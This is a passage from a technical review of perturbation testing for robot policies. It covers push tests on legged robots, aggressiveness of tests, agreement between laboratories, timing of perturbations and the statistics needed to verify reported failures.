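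Tests can differ in two ways. In a Type I difference, two testers use the same set of starting states and pushes but try them in a different order, or one tester uses some of them more or less often than the other does. In a Type II difference, the testers allow different pushes or follow different rules for reacting to what the robot does.

For Type I differences, they prove that no order of testing is better than another on average over every conceivable robot. For example, if the only possible pushes are from the front and from the back, there are four conceivable robots: one never falls, one falls only when pushed from the front, one falls only when pushed from the back, and one falls either way. A tester who starts with the front push causes a fall on the first try with two of the robots and on the second try with one more. Starting with the back push gives the same tally.

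The proof treats every conceivable behaviour as equally likely, which is not true of real robots. Weng and colleagues accept that searching for likely weak points first has worked well on particular systems, and that their theorem would be hard to confirm by experiment. In practice, the theorem implies that pushes chosen to defeat one robot may be mild for another. The researchers compared two learned controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot, under repeated one-second pushes. One was especially vulnerable to pushes from behind and to the left when walking slowly or backwards, while the other had a different weak region. A tester who began with the pushes that defeat the first controller would find its failures quickly but need longer with the second, so the number of pushes before the first fall would be a poor way to compare them.

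The strength of the push is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. In one test state, with Cassie walking at 0.2 m/s and slowing down, the first controller withstood a sideways force of 20 newtons but fell under 10. A laboratory that tested only at 20 newtons would have passed a robot that falls at half that force. Weng and colleagues say such cases are rare with controllers as good as these two, but note that a legged robot need not respond in proportion to a push and could, for instance, be less stiff against a weak one.

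The observed failure rate is a better measure, but it can also be misleading. Weng and colleagues tested driving software in simulation against a car ahead that drove in five different styles. The style that caused crashes most often came from a neural network trained to cause collisions. In one test, the car ahead started 10 metres in front in the next lane, travelling 15 m/s faster. The neural network changed lanes and braked so early and abruptly that the car behind had time to stop. A simpler, hand-written style caused crashes less often overall, but from the same starting state it stayed in its lane longer before cutting in and braking, and the cars collided.

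#### A definition of aggressiveness

Weng and colleagues define *aggressiveness*, meaning how hard a test is on the robot, by looking at where the robot stays safe. For Cassie, a starting state consists of its walking speed and whether it is speeding up, slowing down or moving steadily. The safe set of a test, written Φ, is a set of starting states from which the robot does not fail and does not leave the set, except with a small probability ε. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 if

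Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂

which means that every starting state that is safe under test 1 is also safe under test 2, and test 2 has some safe states that test 1 does not. Under this definition, passing the more aggressive test from a given state does imply passing the milder one from that state, apart from the small allowance ε. If each test has safe states that the other lacks, neither is more aggressive. The learned driving style and the hand-written one are such a pair.

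Checking a claim that one test is at least as aggressive as another takes many runs. The tester first finds the safe set under test 1, then runs test 2 from starting states in that set. If the robot fails, the claim is wrong. If it does not, the tester needs at least

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

runs, where 1 − β is the required confidence. For ε = 0.01 and 99.99% confidence, N is 917. Allowing ε = 0.1 reduces it to 88, and tightening it to 0.001 raises it to 9,206. These figures do not include the runs needed to find the first safe set. Weng and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of the five driving styles and confirmed ten of them with 917 runs each. Four others needed a full map of the second safe set, which took about 2,400 runs on average, and the remaining six ended early with a collision.

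Few laboratories could do hundreds of runs on a physical arm for a comparison of this kind, but others could run both tests from the same 20 or 30 starting scenes. If the robot repeatedly passes the supposedly harder test and fails the easier one from the same scene, the laboratory should report the two results separately and not call either test harder.

Severity levels don't carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. If a laboratory labels both the longer block movements in Pakdamansavoji's benchmark and the stronger jolts in *Imagining Recovery* "severe", there is no reason to expect the two to be equally hard for a policy. A policy that takes new camera images often may recover easily from the block movement and fail after the jolt, while another policy does the opposite. An average over all "severe" perturbations therefore depends on how many of each kind the laboratory included,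 and another laboratory with a different mixture can get a different number from the same robot.

A ranking of tests by aggressiveness also depends on the robots used to establish it. Weng and colleagues compared two sets of pushes on a Cassie that switched at random between the two controllers, and found the first set at least as aggressive as the second. The robot's failure rate was 17% under the first set and 10% under the second. This ranking might not hold for a third controller with a different weak region.

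### Getting the same number twice

Even when two laboratories run the same test on identical robots, chance gives them different fall rates. One may measure 23% and the other 26%. Researchers can accept this difference, but a standards body that wants to print a single figure on a certificate cannot. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, developed a method that makes two laboratories report exactly the same number most of the time.

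The method sorts the possible results into cells of equal width, and each laboratory reports the middle of the cell that its result falls in. For example, if the cells are 10 percentage points wide, with edges at 7%, 17% and 27%, results of 23% and 26% fall in the same cell, and both laboratories report 22%. If the edges are at 14%, 24% and 34%, the laboratories report 19% and 29%, which are further apart than the unrounded results. To make this unlikely, whoever starts the test draws the position of the edges at random and shares it with every laboratory. The chance of an edge falling between 23% and 26% is then 3 in 10. Wider cells reduce that chance but make the reported results less precise.

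The rounding works only if the unrounded results are already close together, and getting them that close takes many tests. Capito and colleagues simulated pushes on a pendulum that a motor tries to keep upright. To guarantee that two repeats would agree at least 60% of the time, with an error of at most 10 percentage points, they needed 145,800 simulated tests per repeat. They ran 100 repeats for each of three controllers and got identical results every time. For a simulated two-legged robot called Rabbit, they allowed an error of 20 points, and each repeat took 10,939 tests. All 35 repeats agreed for each of two controllers. At three minutes per test, 10,939 tests on a physical robot would take 547 hours.

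The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula in the paper gives cells about 29 percentage points wide for Rabbit, so two fairly different fall rates can share a cell. The comparison with ordinary practice is still useful. Testers commonly stop when the margin of error is small relative to the estimate. Capito and colleagues applied this rule 35 times to each of Rabbit's two controllers and compared every result for one with every result for the other. In 35 of the 1,225 pairs, the controller more likely to fall looked safer. A laboratory that ran the test once on each controller would therefore have had about a 3% chance of picking the wrong one.

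*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (a statistical query estimates an average from samples) reduces the number of tests by accounting for how much the results vary. It tries the method on a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. In the first experiment, the robot repeatedly moved its hand back to a reference point while the researchers measured the error. Each run took 598 to 601 movements, and 196 of 200 repeats gave the same answer as the first run. In the second experiment, the robot received random walking commands, and the researchers scored how badly it followed them on a scale from 0 to 1. One run took 240 tests over three days and gave a score of 0.39. Another run a week later, which chose its commands differently, took 222 tests in one day and gave the same score.

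The cells in the walking test were about 0.08 wide, so the two scores agreed to within that amount. The researchers say they chose settings this loose because stricter ones would have needed an impractical number of tests. Both runs used the same robot in the same place, without pushes. The runs are good evidence that the method is repeatable, but they can't show whether a second laboratory with its own robot would also have reported 0.39.

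The paper's argument also doesn't support its claim that two runs will agree at least 90% of the time wherever the cell edges are, as long as both laboratories use the same edges. The claim can't be true in general, because if the robot's true score lies exactly on an edge, each laboratory's result is about equally likely to fall on either side, and the two will disagree about half the time however many tests they run. The 200 hand-movement repeats probably agreed so well because their results varied by much less than the width of a cell.

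Suppose two laboratories run a perturbation test with a yes-or-no outcome on a policy that truly recovers from a nudge half the time. For results accurate to 10 percentage points, the paper's formula gives cells 19 points wide, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 rollouts per laboratory at 95% confidence. Even if the laboratories round their results using the same randomly placed cell edges, they will report different numbers about 22% of the time. With 20 rollouts each, which is closer to common practice, they will differ about 57% of the time.

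All of this accounts only for chance variation. If the second laboratory's gripper is worn and the policy recovers 35% of the time there, more rollouts will make it more certain that the two laboratories' results differ.

### Testing at more than one site

Differences between sites can be hard to notice even when the equipment is nominally the same. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran its tests on three workstations in one room, each with its own low-cost arms and cameras. All seven policies for a given task ran on the same workstation so that differences between workstations would not affect the ranking. The team acknowledges that it therefore could not check whether a policy would score the same on two workstations, and it plans to run some of the same policies and tasks on several of them.

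Testing the policies on the same workstation did not fully protect the ranking. The front camera on one workstation was misaligned, and a wrist camera on another was slightly blurred, during tests of every policy except MolmoAct 2. The team says that either fault could have lowered the affected policies' scores. Alternating between policies during testing, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend, would spread such faults across all of them.

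Two larger projects try to make results comparable between groups in opposite ways. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026), in *ManipulationNet*, send standard kits of objects and written protocols to laboratories around the world, which test their own robots on tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. Software at each laboratory gives the instructions as the test runs and sends the results to a central server, and a committee scores them by the same rules. Chen and colleagues consider the kits insufficient on their own because, if a laboratory reports its results only in a paper or a video, others have little assurance that it followed the protocol or judged success as strictly as everyone else.

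*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) instead brings the policies to shared robots, which developers connect to remotely. It standardises the robots, workspace layout, lighting and scene resets between rollouts, and has 18 tasks on physical robots and 42 in simulation. Having only one physical set-up to maintain makes it much easier to keep conditions the same for every policy. But a policy's score may depend on something peculiar to that set-up, and repeating the test there cannot reveal it. In measurement terms, shared robots can make results repeatable, but checking whether they are reproducible requires other set-ups, such as distributed kits.

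In Yakefu and colleagues' remote-access service, each policy runs on its developer's computer and sends commands to the robot. Yakefu and colleagues admit that they can't check which policy is running, and that in theory a person could be steering the robot. They rely on developers' integrity and encourage them to publish their code.

For perturbation tests, a shared site could install one motorised slide and use it on every policy. A kit could include a slide, or at least a mat with marked positions, and the software could tell the tester which mark to use only when the rollout begins. Laboratories would then have a common script without giving developers the chance to train for it. The kit would also have to control how the person moves the object, because two people may nudge identical cups differently.

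The impacts on Digit, the moving bin of Zhao and colleagues, and the replayed jolts in *Imagining Recovery* are the perturbation results with good numbers, and each comes from a single research team. RoboArena and RoboColosseum tested policies at many sites but kept the scene the same within each comparison. None of these studies measures whether two laboratories would get the same result from the same perturbation.

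Measuring agreement between testers and between laboratories would require two laboratories with the same model of robot, the same trained policy and the same written perturbation. Two testers would each run the test at both laboratories. If the scores differ mainly between testers, the cause is how they move the object, and if they differ mainly between laboratories, it is the robot or the room. Detecting a drop from 70% success to 50% with 80% probability would require about 90 rollouts on each side of the comparison, and detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would require about 350. The first laboratory should also repeat its test after the second has finished, in case its conditions have changed, as they did for the policy that stopped folding T-shirts after its laboratory was reorganised.

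## When the perturbation should arrive

A written perturbation also needs a trigger, the rule for when it starts. "Move the cup after two seconds" can be a different test for different policies, because one may have its fingers around the cup by then while another is still halfway to it.

### One schedule, two speeds

This difference can be large. *Imagining Recovery* had three policies perform each skill 20 times in simulation without interference, and recorded the fewest steps, or movement commands to the arm, that each policy needed to succeed. GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA, finished its fastest push in 42 steps, while π0, from Physical Intelligence, took 61.

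If a laboratory perturbed both policies at step 33, GR00T N1.7 would be 79% of the way through its fastest push, with 9 steps left, while π0 would be 54% through, with 28 left. If both policies took a new camera image every eight steps, GR00T N1.7 would get one or two images showing the change before it was due to finish, and π0 would get three or four. The team avoids this mismatch by setting triggers at 30%, 55% and 75% of each policy's own fastest time. The table gives the triggers rounded down to a whole step.

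| Trigger | GR00T N1.7 (fastest push 42 steps) | π0 (fastest push 61 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | step 33, or 79% | step 33, or 54% |
| 30% of fastest push | step 12 | step 18 |
| 55% of fastest push | step 23 | step 33 |
| 75% of fastest push | step 31 | step 45 |

These counts determined when the instruction changed. For collisions and moved objects, the team similarly measured the phases of each policy's undisturbed rollouts.

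The difference between perturbing at a fixed step and at a fixed fraction of the way through depends on the skill. For picking up a cube, the three policies' fastest times were 59, 60 and 63 steps. Step 33 would fall between 52% and 56% of the way through each of these, so a fixed step would have worked almost as well as a fraction.

### Clock time, fraction or event

A clock trigger is the easiest to carry out and suits disturbances unrelated to what the robot is doing. If people bump into a robot at random moments, once a minute on average, a robot that takes 6 seconds per task will be interrupted in about 10% of tasks, and one that takes 12 seconds in about 18%. A test that delivers exactly one bump per rollout doesn't measure this disadvantage of slower robots.

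A trigger at a fraction of the task compares policies at a similar stage of their work, but the laboratory must first run every policy undisturbed. The fastest success is an unreliable basis for calculating when to trigger. If GR00T N1.7 typically needed 60 steps for a push, a perturbation at step 23 would arrive 38% of the way through a typical push, not 55%. More practice rollouts can lower the fastest time but never raise it, so a median would be steadier. Even then, two policies at 55% may be doing different things, because one may reach the object quickly and grasp it slowly while the other does the reverse. The team partly deals with this by applying the fraction to one phase. It moves objects during the approach, before contact, and forces the gripper open while the arm is carrying something.

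An event trigger starts the perturbation when the robot reaches a given situation, rather than at a set time. In CALVIN-MAX, Pakdamansavoji normally introduces the change when the gripper comes within 6 cm of the object, a distance chosen so that the typical onset falls near the middle of the instruction. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the simulated benchmark on which CALVIN-MAX builds, uses 18 cm. If the robot never meets the condition, the change never happens. In CALVIN-MAX, this prevented 6.0% of the planned changes to what the robot sees, and 7.6% of those to the objects or the path, even though the robot had started the instruction.

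When a tester carries out an event trigger by hand, their reaction time makes the robot's speed affect the test again. If the tester needs a quarter of a second to react to the 6 cm mark, an arm moving at 6 cm/s will be 4.5 cm from the cup when the cup moves, and an arm moving at 20 cm/s will be 1 cm away. Software that reads the joint sensors could sound a tone earlier for faster arms, so that the cup starts moving at the same distance each time.

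### Why each policy needs its own version of the change

A script can't always make the same change for every policy. A rollout in CALVIN is a chain of five instructions in one scene, such as moving a block and then switching off a light. By the third instruction, one policy may have left the red block beside the drawer and another at the edge of the table. If the script moved the block to fixed coordinates, the block might travel 12 cm for the first policy and 3 cm for the second, or land inside another object.

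This is why Pakdamansavoji works out each change from the policy's own undisturbed run. In an audit of 400 of these changes, all for one policy, 398 left the task possible and 2 were unclear.

With this method, the change takes effect in different cases for different policies. A policy that often fails early in the chain never reaches many of the planned changes, and those cases keep their undisturbed result. This makes weak policies look more robust than they are. Over the 1,377 cases that cover the eight main changes, the policies RoboFlamingo and FLOWER lost 4.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so they seem about equally robust. But the change took effect in only 55% of RoboFlamingo's cases, compared with 81% of FLOWER's. In those cases alone, RoboFlamingo lost 8.0 points and FLOWER lost 5.7.

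### Before or during the movement

A drop in success between undisturbed and disturbed rollouts can reflect both the changed scene and the change arriving while the robot is moving. Zhang and colleagues compared 8,000 such pairs of rollouts in simulation. Success rates fell for all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 points, and moving the target caused the largest drop for eleven of them. The comparison shows that changes during a task reduce success, but not how much of the reduction comes from their timing.

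Pakdamansavoji separates the effects by running each case three times, with identical actions up to the start of the affected instruction. In one run nothing changes. In another, the change is there from the start of that instruction. In the remaining run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving. The total loss then splits exactly:

(mid-motion − undisturbed) = (from the start − undisturbed) + (mid-motion − from the start)

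The last term is the effect of timing. Pakdamansavoji formed hypotheses on a small set of cases, fixed them, and then ran ten policies on 1,526 new cases each. Averaged over the policies and the eight main changes, success was 69.9% with no change, 60.5% with the change in place from the start, and 63.0% with the change arriving mid-motion. Meeting the change late was therefore slightly easier on average, but this depended on the kind of change:

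- Changes to what the robot sees, such as a shifted camera, image noise, new lighting or clutter, cost 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4).
- Physical changes, such as a moved object, an obstacle or a push on the arm, showed no detectable effect of timing. The estimate was 0.6 points worse mid-motion, with an interval from 2.2 worse to 0.9 better.

Policies probably do better when the change arrives mid-motion because they have already made progress on the task. In one example chosen to illustrate the effect, FLOWER had already reached a light switch when noise corrupted its view, and it turned the light off within 15 steps. When the noise was present from the start, the light was still on after 100 steps. To test this explanation, Pakdamansavoji let the change arrive mid-motion, then returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction.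 All ten policies did worse after the reset, by 3.0 to 20.4 points, though partly because they had fewer steps left.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted the camera for three policies. X-VLA succeeded 68.2% of the time with the normal view, 1.3% with the camera shifted from the start and 12.4% with a shift mid-task. It solved 106 cases with the normal view and with the mid-task shift but failed them when the camera was shifted from the start. In 74 of those failures, the arm never came within 18 cm of its target. The other two policies' success rates were about 4 percentage points higher with the mid-task shift than with the shift from the start.

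A head start helps much less when the target moves, because some of the robot's progress was towards the old position. It was uncommon for the robot to keep reaching for that position, which it passed through in only 27 of the 150 failures after the target moved.

The lack of a detectable effect for physical changes does not show that there is none, because the figure is a net result in which lost progress and useful progress may cancel out. The figure also mostly compares the start of the instruction with the point at which the gripper is 6 cm away, so it provides little evidence about the moment of contact. About half of the planned changes to objects and paths took effect, compared with three quarters of the changes to what the robot sees. The difference between the two kinds of change was statistically significant for only four of the ten policies when each was analyzed separately.

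Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one while the change stayed in place. A test that stops once the robot has grasped the moved cup will miss this effect. The effect was about the same whether the change arrived mid-motion or was there from the start.

### Early, middle and late

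The simulated tests in *Imagining Recovery* vary the onset of the perturbation in finer steps. The team concludes that success rates stay nearly constant across onsets for physical perturbations but vary widely for instruction changes. Averages over the four kinds of physical perturbation support this, but the results for each kind are less uniform. The table shows success rates for π0.5, a successor to π0, without the recovery method. Each entry for a physical perturbation covers 200 rollouts, and the instruction changes were tested in a different simulator.

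| Change | At 30% | At 55% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision that knocks the arm aside | 35.0% | 29.5% | 46.5% |
| Gripper forced open, object dropped | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Target moved 12 cm | 51.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Target tipped over | 30.5% | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| Average of the four | 45.6% | 41.0% | 43.8% |
| Average of nine instruction changes | 59.6% | 19.0% | 28.0% |

The average combines two opposite trends: π0.5 handled later collisions better and later moves of the target worse. Results from the other six policies without the recovery method suggest that this is more than chance. All seven did better after a collision at 75% than at 30%, while five did worse after a move at 75% and the other two were almost unchanged. A plausible explanation is that less of the task remains after a late collision, while the arm has less room to change course after a late move.

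The team explains the near-constant averages by saying that a physical perturbation invalidates the policy's learned approach, however far the robot has got. This explanation fits the averages better than the individual rows. A laboratory that tests only moved objects should not assume that it doesn't matter when the perturbation arrives.

Timing matters far more when the instruction changes. When the team told π0.5 to pick up a different cube, it succeeded 87% of the time if the new instruction came at 30% of its fastest pick time, but never at 55% or 75%. Its fastest pick took 63 steps, so the 30% and 55% onsets were only 16 steps apart. The team attributes the drop to the policy locking onto the object it is already handling. In CALVIN-MAX, a revised instruction also hurt performance more when it came mid-motion, by 9.4 points, but Pakdamansavoji treats that result as exploratory because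 the 230 cases behind it also shaped the hypotheses.

### Leaving the moment to chance

Weng and colleagues let their ram strike Digit at any point in its stride because they thought it unfair to force every robot into the same phase.

A good argument for random timing is that a fixed phase can decide which controller looks better. An impact just as the left foot leaves the ground, for example, might come at one controller's strongest moment and another's weakest. Random timing also measures how often the robot falls over the whole stride, which the owner of a building needs to know because people in a corridor can bump into a humanoid at any phase.

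But random timing can hide a weakness. If one controller always stays up when hit in one half of its stride but only 20% of the time in the other half, and another stays up 60% of the time throughout, both score 60%, although an engineer could do much more with the first result. The laboratory can find the weakness while keeping the test fair by dividing the stride into, say, four equal parts and giving every controller the same number of impacts in each part, at random moments within it. The Digit tests had too few impacts per controller for this kind of analysis.

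The argument for random timing is weaker for a robot arm than for a walking robot, which repeats its stride. An arm fetching a cup approaches, grasps and lifts it only once. If the tester moves the cup at a random moment, the move may come before the grasp in one rollout and pull the cup out of the gripper in the next. These are different perturbations, so the laboratory should at least fix the phase and randomize only the moment within it.

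### A simulated person who reacts to the robot

An improvising tester watches the robot and decides when to intervene. A script can imitate some of this by linking several event triggers. RoboHD, the simulated kitchen benchmark in *Tripwire*, does this with a virtual person who goes through five stages: idle, approach, wait, act and leave. The person moves to the next stage when the robot reaches a particular state, such as grasping or releasing an object, bringing its gripper near a target, or opening a door to a set angle. If the person is blocking the robot's route, they step aside once the robot comes within 0.5 metres. Slow and fast robots therefore meet the person at the same stage of their work, even if they reach that stage at different times.

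All four policies tested on RoboHD succeeded less than half as often when the person was present. The success rate of the best policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, fell from 61.9% to 20.8%. Touching the person also counts as a failure, so these figures reflect both contact and failure to complete the task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 touched the person in roughly half of its rollouts. When the person moved an object that the robot needed, the policy succeeded in 3 of 42 scenes.

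RoboHD scripts how people react to the robot, so every policy faces the same rules and other laboratories can repeat the test. But developers can learn the rules too. If people always step aside at 0.5 metres, a policy trained on these scenes could learn to drive towards anyone in its way, which would be a bad habit around real people. The perturbations a robot faces also depend on its competence, since a robot that never opens the fridge will never have the door closed on it. *Tripwire* does not compare the reacting person with one who acts at preset times, so it does not show how much harder the reactions make the test.

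A laboratory with a physical robot could borrow the method by giving the tester a card with a few rules, such as sliding the bowl away when the gripper closes on the spoon and putting the bowl back when the gripper opens. The tester would still react to the robot, but two testers with the same card would react to the same events.

### When a person delivers the perturbation

The simulated results suggest that small timing errors matter little when a tester moves an object by hand. π0.5's success rate fell 14 points when the target began moving at 75% of the approach instead of 30%. If the loss is roughly even across that range, a timing error of 5% of the approach changes the success rate by about 1.5 points. With 20 rollouts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 22 points either way. A tester's habits matter more, because one who always moves the cup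 early may score the same policy 10 or more points higher than one who always moves it late. When the perturbation is a new instruction, even a short delay can decide the result, so software should send the instruction.

These numbers may not carry over to hardware. In simulation, the target jumps to its new position instantly, while a hand takes most of a second to move it and may block the camera. The simulated perturbations that move an object also begin before contact, but a person can interfere during contact, when an error may be hardest to undo, as the robot's falls with the giant cube suggest.

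A simulator can also pause while the robot computes. In RoboHD, the physics pauses whenever the AI agent supervising the policy is deciding what to do. On the team's physical robot, each such decision took 4.3 seconds, and if a person moves a mug during that time, the scene changes before the robot can respond. In 40 physical trials in which people blocked the arm or moved the target, the policy alone succeeded once, and a supervising agent that had to wait for each action to end succeeded 5 times. An agent that wrote small monitoring programs to stop the robot immediately succeeded 25 times.

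The physical tests in *Imagining Recovery* used the same three onsets, but the paper reports results by onset only for the policy with the recovery method. That policy succeeded in 32 of 35 rollouts with an early perturbation, 29 of 35 with one in the middle and 29 of 30 with a late one. These results therefore cannot show whether the onset mattered to the policy without the method. Even if the paper had reported both, six or seven rollouts per onset in each condition would have been enough to detect only a very large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 51% to 37%, as π0.5 showed in simulation, would require about 190 physical rollouts at each of the two onsets compared.

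Few laboratories will run that many rollouts to study timing alone. With fewer rollouts, testers can choose an early, a middle and a late onset for each kind of perturbation, give every policy the same number of rollouts at each, and film them to measure when the perturbation actually began. A tester's habit of acting early or late then affects all the policies in a similar way, and other laboratories can see which onsets the score covers.

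## What it takes to verify a reported failure

Suppose a laboratory reports that a policy fails when a tester slides the cup just before the gripper closes. The laboratory could be making three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The robot failed once | A film and a record of the rollout, and a success criterion written beforehand |
| The robot fails often under this perturbation | Repeated replays of the perturbation, with every result counted |
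| The perturbation causes the failures | The same replays, plus rollouts from the same starting scene in which nobody interferes |

A single failure is the easiest to verify, because anyone with the film and the criterion can judge it themselves. One failure can be important on its own, for example if the arm hit someone.

Verifying a claim about how often a failure occurs takes many replays, because nearly identical perturbations can have opposite outcomes, as impacts on Digit at 3.214 and 3.216 m/s did in tests by Weng and colleagues.

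Nobody can repeat a physical rollout exactly with only the perturbation removed, so a claim about cause has to rest on a comparison of failure rates. If a policy fails in 40% of perturbed rollouts and 10% of undisturbed ones, the perturbation accounts for at least three quarters of the failures in the perturbed rollouts. Up to a quarter would have happened anyway, and the video of any one failure may not show whether the perturbation caused it.

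### How many replays and how many controls

A natural way to check a reported failure is to replay the perturbation five times and see whether the robot fails again. The table shows the probability of at least one failure in those five replays for different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 5 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
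| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 40% | 92% | 6 |
| 80% | over 99% | 2 |

If the perturbation makes the policy fail 40% of the time, five replays will show at least one failure with probability 92%. But if the undisturbed policy fails 10% of the time, five rollouts without the perturbation will show at least one with probability 41%. Reproducing the failure at least once in five replays is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation had any effect. Counting the failures helps, since two or more in five rollouts would occur 66% of the time at the higher rate and 8% at the lower one.

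Five successful replays don't refute a reported failure, because a perturbation that causes failure 20% of the time would still produce five successes in a row about one time in three.

The laboratory therefore needs to alternate the replays with undisturbed controls from the same starting scenes. With 20 of each, a typical result at these rates would be 8 failures with the perturbation and 2 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. With 30 of each, a typical result would be 12 and 3, a gap that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The laboratory needs about 32 rollouts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

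A control should also include everything about the perturbation except the suspected cause of the failure. When a tester slides a cup, a hand enters the camera's view, and the hand alone might confuse the policy, so in some controls the tester could reach in and touch the cup without moving it. Pakdamansavoji built a similar control into CALVIN-MAX, in which the software moves a block and puts it back a few steps later.

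It also helps to know whether the robot could have succeeded. To check this, a person can steer the same arm through the perturbed scene by remote control. If the person can't pick up the cup either, the tester has made the task impossible and learned little about the policy.

### Failures found by searching

The numbers above apply only if the laboratory chose the perturbation before seeing any results. Testers who look for failures usually try many perturbations and report the ones followed by a failure. If a tester tries 50 perturbations, once each, on a policy that randomly fails 10% of the time, she should expect five failures even if none of the perturbations has any effect. Videos of those five trials will look convincing because each shows a perturbation followed by a failure.

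The remedy is to replay each candidate perturbation and exclude the original rollout from the count. Suppose 5 of 50 perturbations raise the failure rate to 40% and the other 45 have no effect. The tester runs 20 new rollouts of each perturbation that produced a failure, and keeps the perturbation only if the policy fails in at least 6 of them. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Invented example | Harmful perturbations | Harmless perturbations |
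|---|---|---|
| Tried | 5 | 45 |
| Followed by a failure on the first try | 2 | 4.5 |
| Kept after 20 fresh replays | 1.7 | 0.05 |

Fresh replays, which take about 130 rollouts, cut the share of reported failures that are due to chance from more than two thirds to almost none. The search still misses three of the five harmful perturbations, because it tried each of those three only once and the policy happened to succeed.

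Including the original failure would bias the estimated failure rate upwards. If the policy fails once in five replays, the estimate is 20%, but adding the failure that prompted the replays makes it 2 out of 6, or 33%.

CALVIN-MAX shows how much an effect can shrink on new cases. In the small set of cases that Pakdamansavoji used to form hypotheses, the effect of timing differed by 9.3 percentage points between changes to what the robot sees and physical changes. On new cases the difference was 6.0 points, and it was smaller for nine of the ten policies. Some of the new cases shared a chain of instructions with the old ones, and without those the difference was 4.8 points. The difference remained, but publishing only the first figure would have overstated it by half or more.

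*Where World Models Break* (2026), a paper on finding errors in models that predict what a robot will see, recommends reporting how the search worked, including its budget, and retesting each discovered case with new random seeds. It warns that a high score during the search does not establish that the error will recur. The same information would also be useful in a report of a perturbation test, along with the number of perturbations the tester tried and discarded.

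### Perturbing only the rollouts that succeeded

A tester might run the policy undisturbed first and then perturb only the scenes in which it succeeded, since a scene where the robot fails anyway is little use for measuring the perturbation's effect. This creates a similar bias because some of the successes were lucky and may not repeat on the next attempt.

For example, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, as the controller of a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn the model receives camera images and outputs a target position for a gripper, and ordinary software moves the arm there. When asked to pick up a named object from among several, it succeeded in 42 of 50 rollouts. For the perturbation tests, the team took eight layouts that the model had solved without disturbance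 and ran it once on each layout under six changes.

| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 |
| Camera images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 of 8 |
| No head camera | 6 of 8 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 of 8 |
| Every movement shifted at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 of 8 |
| Signs of the position coordinates reversed | 4 of 8 |

All six changes were in effect from the first turn, so these tests mostly cover altered conditions rather than interference partway through a task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layouts puts the undisturbed result at the maximum, so a perturbation can only lower the count.

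How much this matters depends on why the model failed 8 of the 50 original rollouts. If some layouts are too hard for it, the eight chosen ones are easy, and 8 of 8 is a fair baseline. If the failures are random, the model would succeed on each of these eight layouts about 84% of the time, and would succeed on six or fewer in 37% of repeats without any perturbation. The results for mirrored images and the missing head camera could then be due to chance. The two results of 3 out of 8 are much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a count that low less than 1% of the time. Running the unperturbed model again on the same eight layouts would have shown which explanation is closer to the truth.

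Zhang and colleagues avoided the opposite mistake of replacing a failure with a successful rerun. With only the right wrist camera, the model inspected a quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure on one layout and ran out of time before it found the corkscrew it was looking for. It succeeded when given more time. They reported the rerun but left it out of the table.

CALVIN-MAX gives a rough measure of what a tester misses by perturbing only successes, because it scores every case whether or not the undisturbed run succeeded. Across the ten policies and 13,770 cases, 1,208 successes (8.8% of all cases) became failures after the perturbation. But 255 failures became successes, perhaps because the perturbation kept the policy from making a mistake, so the net loss was 6.9 percentage points. For the policy 3D Diffuser Actor, 135 successes became failures and 51 failures became successes, so counting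 only the lost successes would overstate its net loss by more than half.

### Rebuilding a failure in simulation

Simulation makes hundreds of replays practical if a laboratory can rebuild the physical scene accurately enough. The laboratory needs to know the shape, size, position, mass and friction of every object, the positions of the robot's base, the table and the cameras, and the recorded movements of the arm. For a perturbation test, it also needs to know the path of the object that the tester moved, or the force of the push.

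The laboratory can then send the recorded movements to the simulated arm, which tests whether the same movements have the same result, or it can run the policy itself in the rebuilt scene. The second test is harder because the policy reacts to simulated images, and small differences from the real images add up.

Replaying recorded movements in simulation can reproduce physical outcomes very well. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) replayed 10 successful and 10 failed physical rollouts for each of seven tasks. In the rebuilt scenes, all 70 successes succeeded again and all 70 failures failed again, though the true agreement could still be as low as 97% at 95% confidence. But the team rebuilt its own scenes, and the check involved no perturbations. Some failures are also easier to reproduce than others. A gripper that misses a cup by 5 cm will miss it in almost any simulator, but whether a cup slips out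 of the fingers depends on friction, which is hard to measure.

Agreement is much lower for recordings that a team did not make itself. *Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rebuild 500 randomly selected recordings from DROID, a public robot dataset. The replay matched the original in 242 cases (48.4%), even though the rule for a match was lenient. Three AI judges compared still images, and one favourable verdict was enough. In the failed replays, the gripper often nudged an object without lifting it, or the software had rebuilt the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. Clutter, poor light and hidden objects made these failures more likely.

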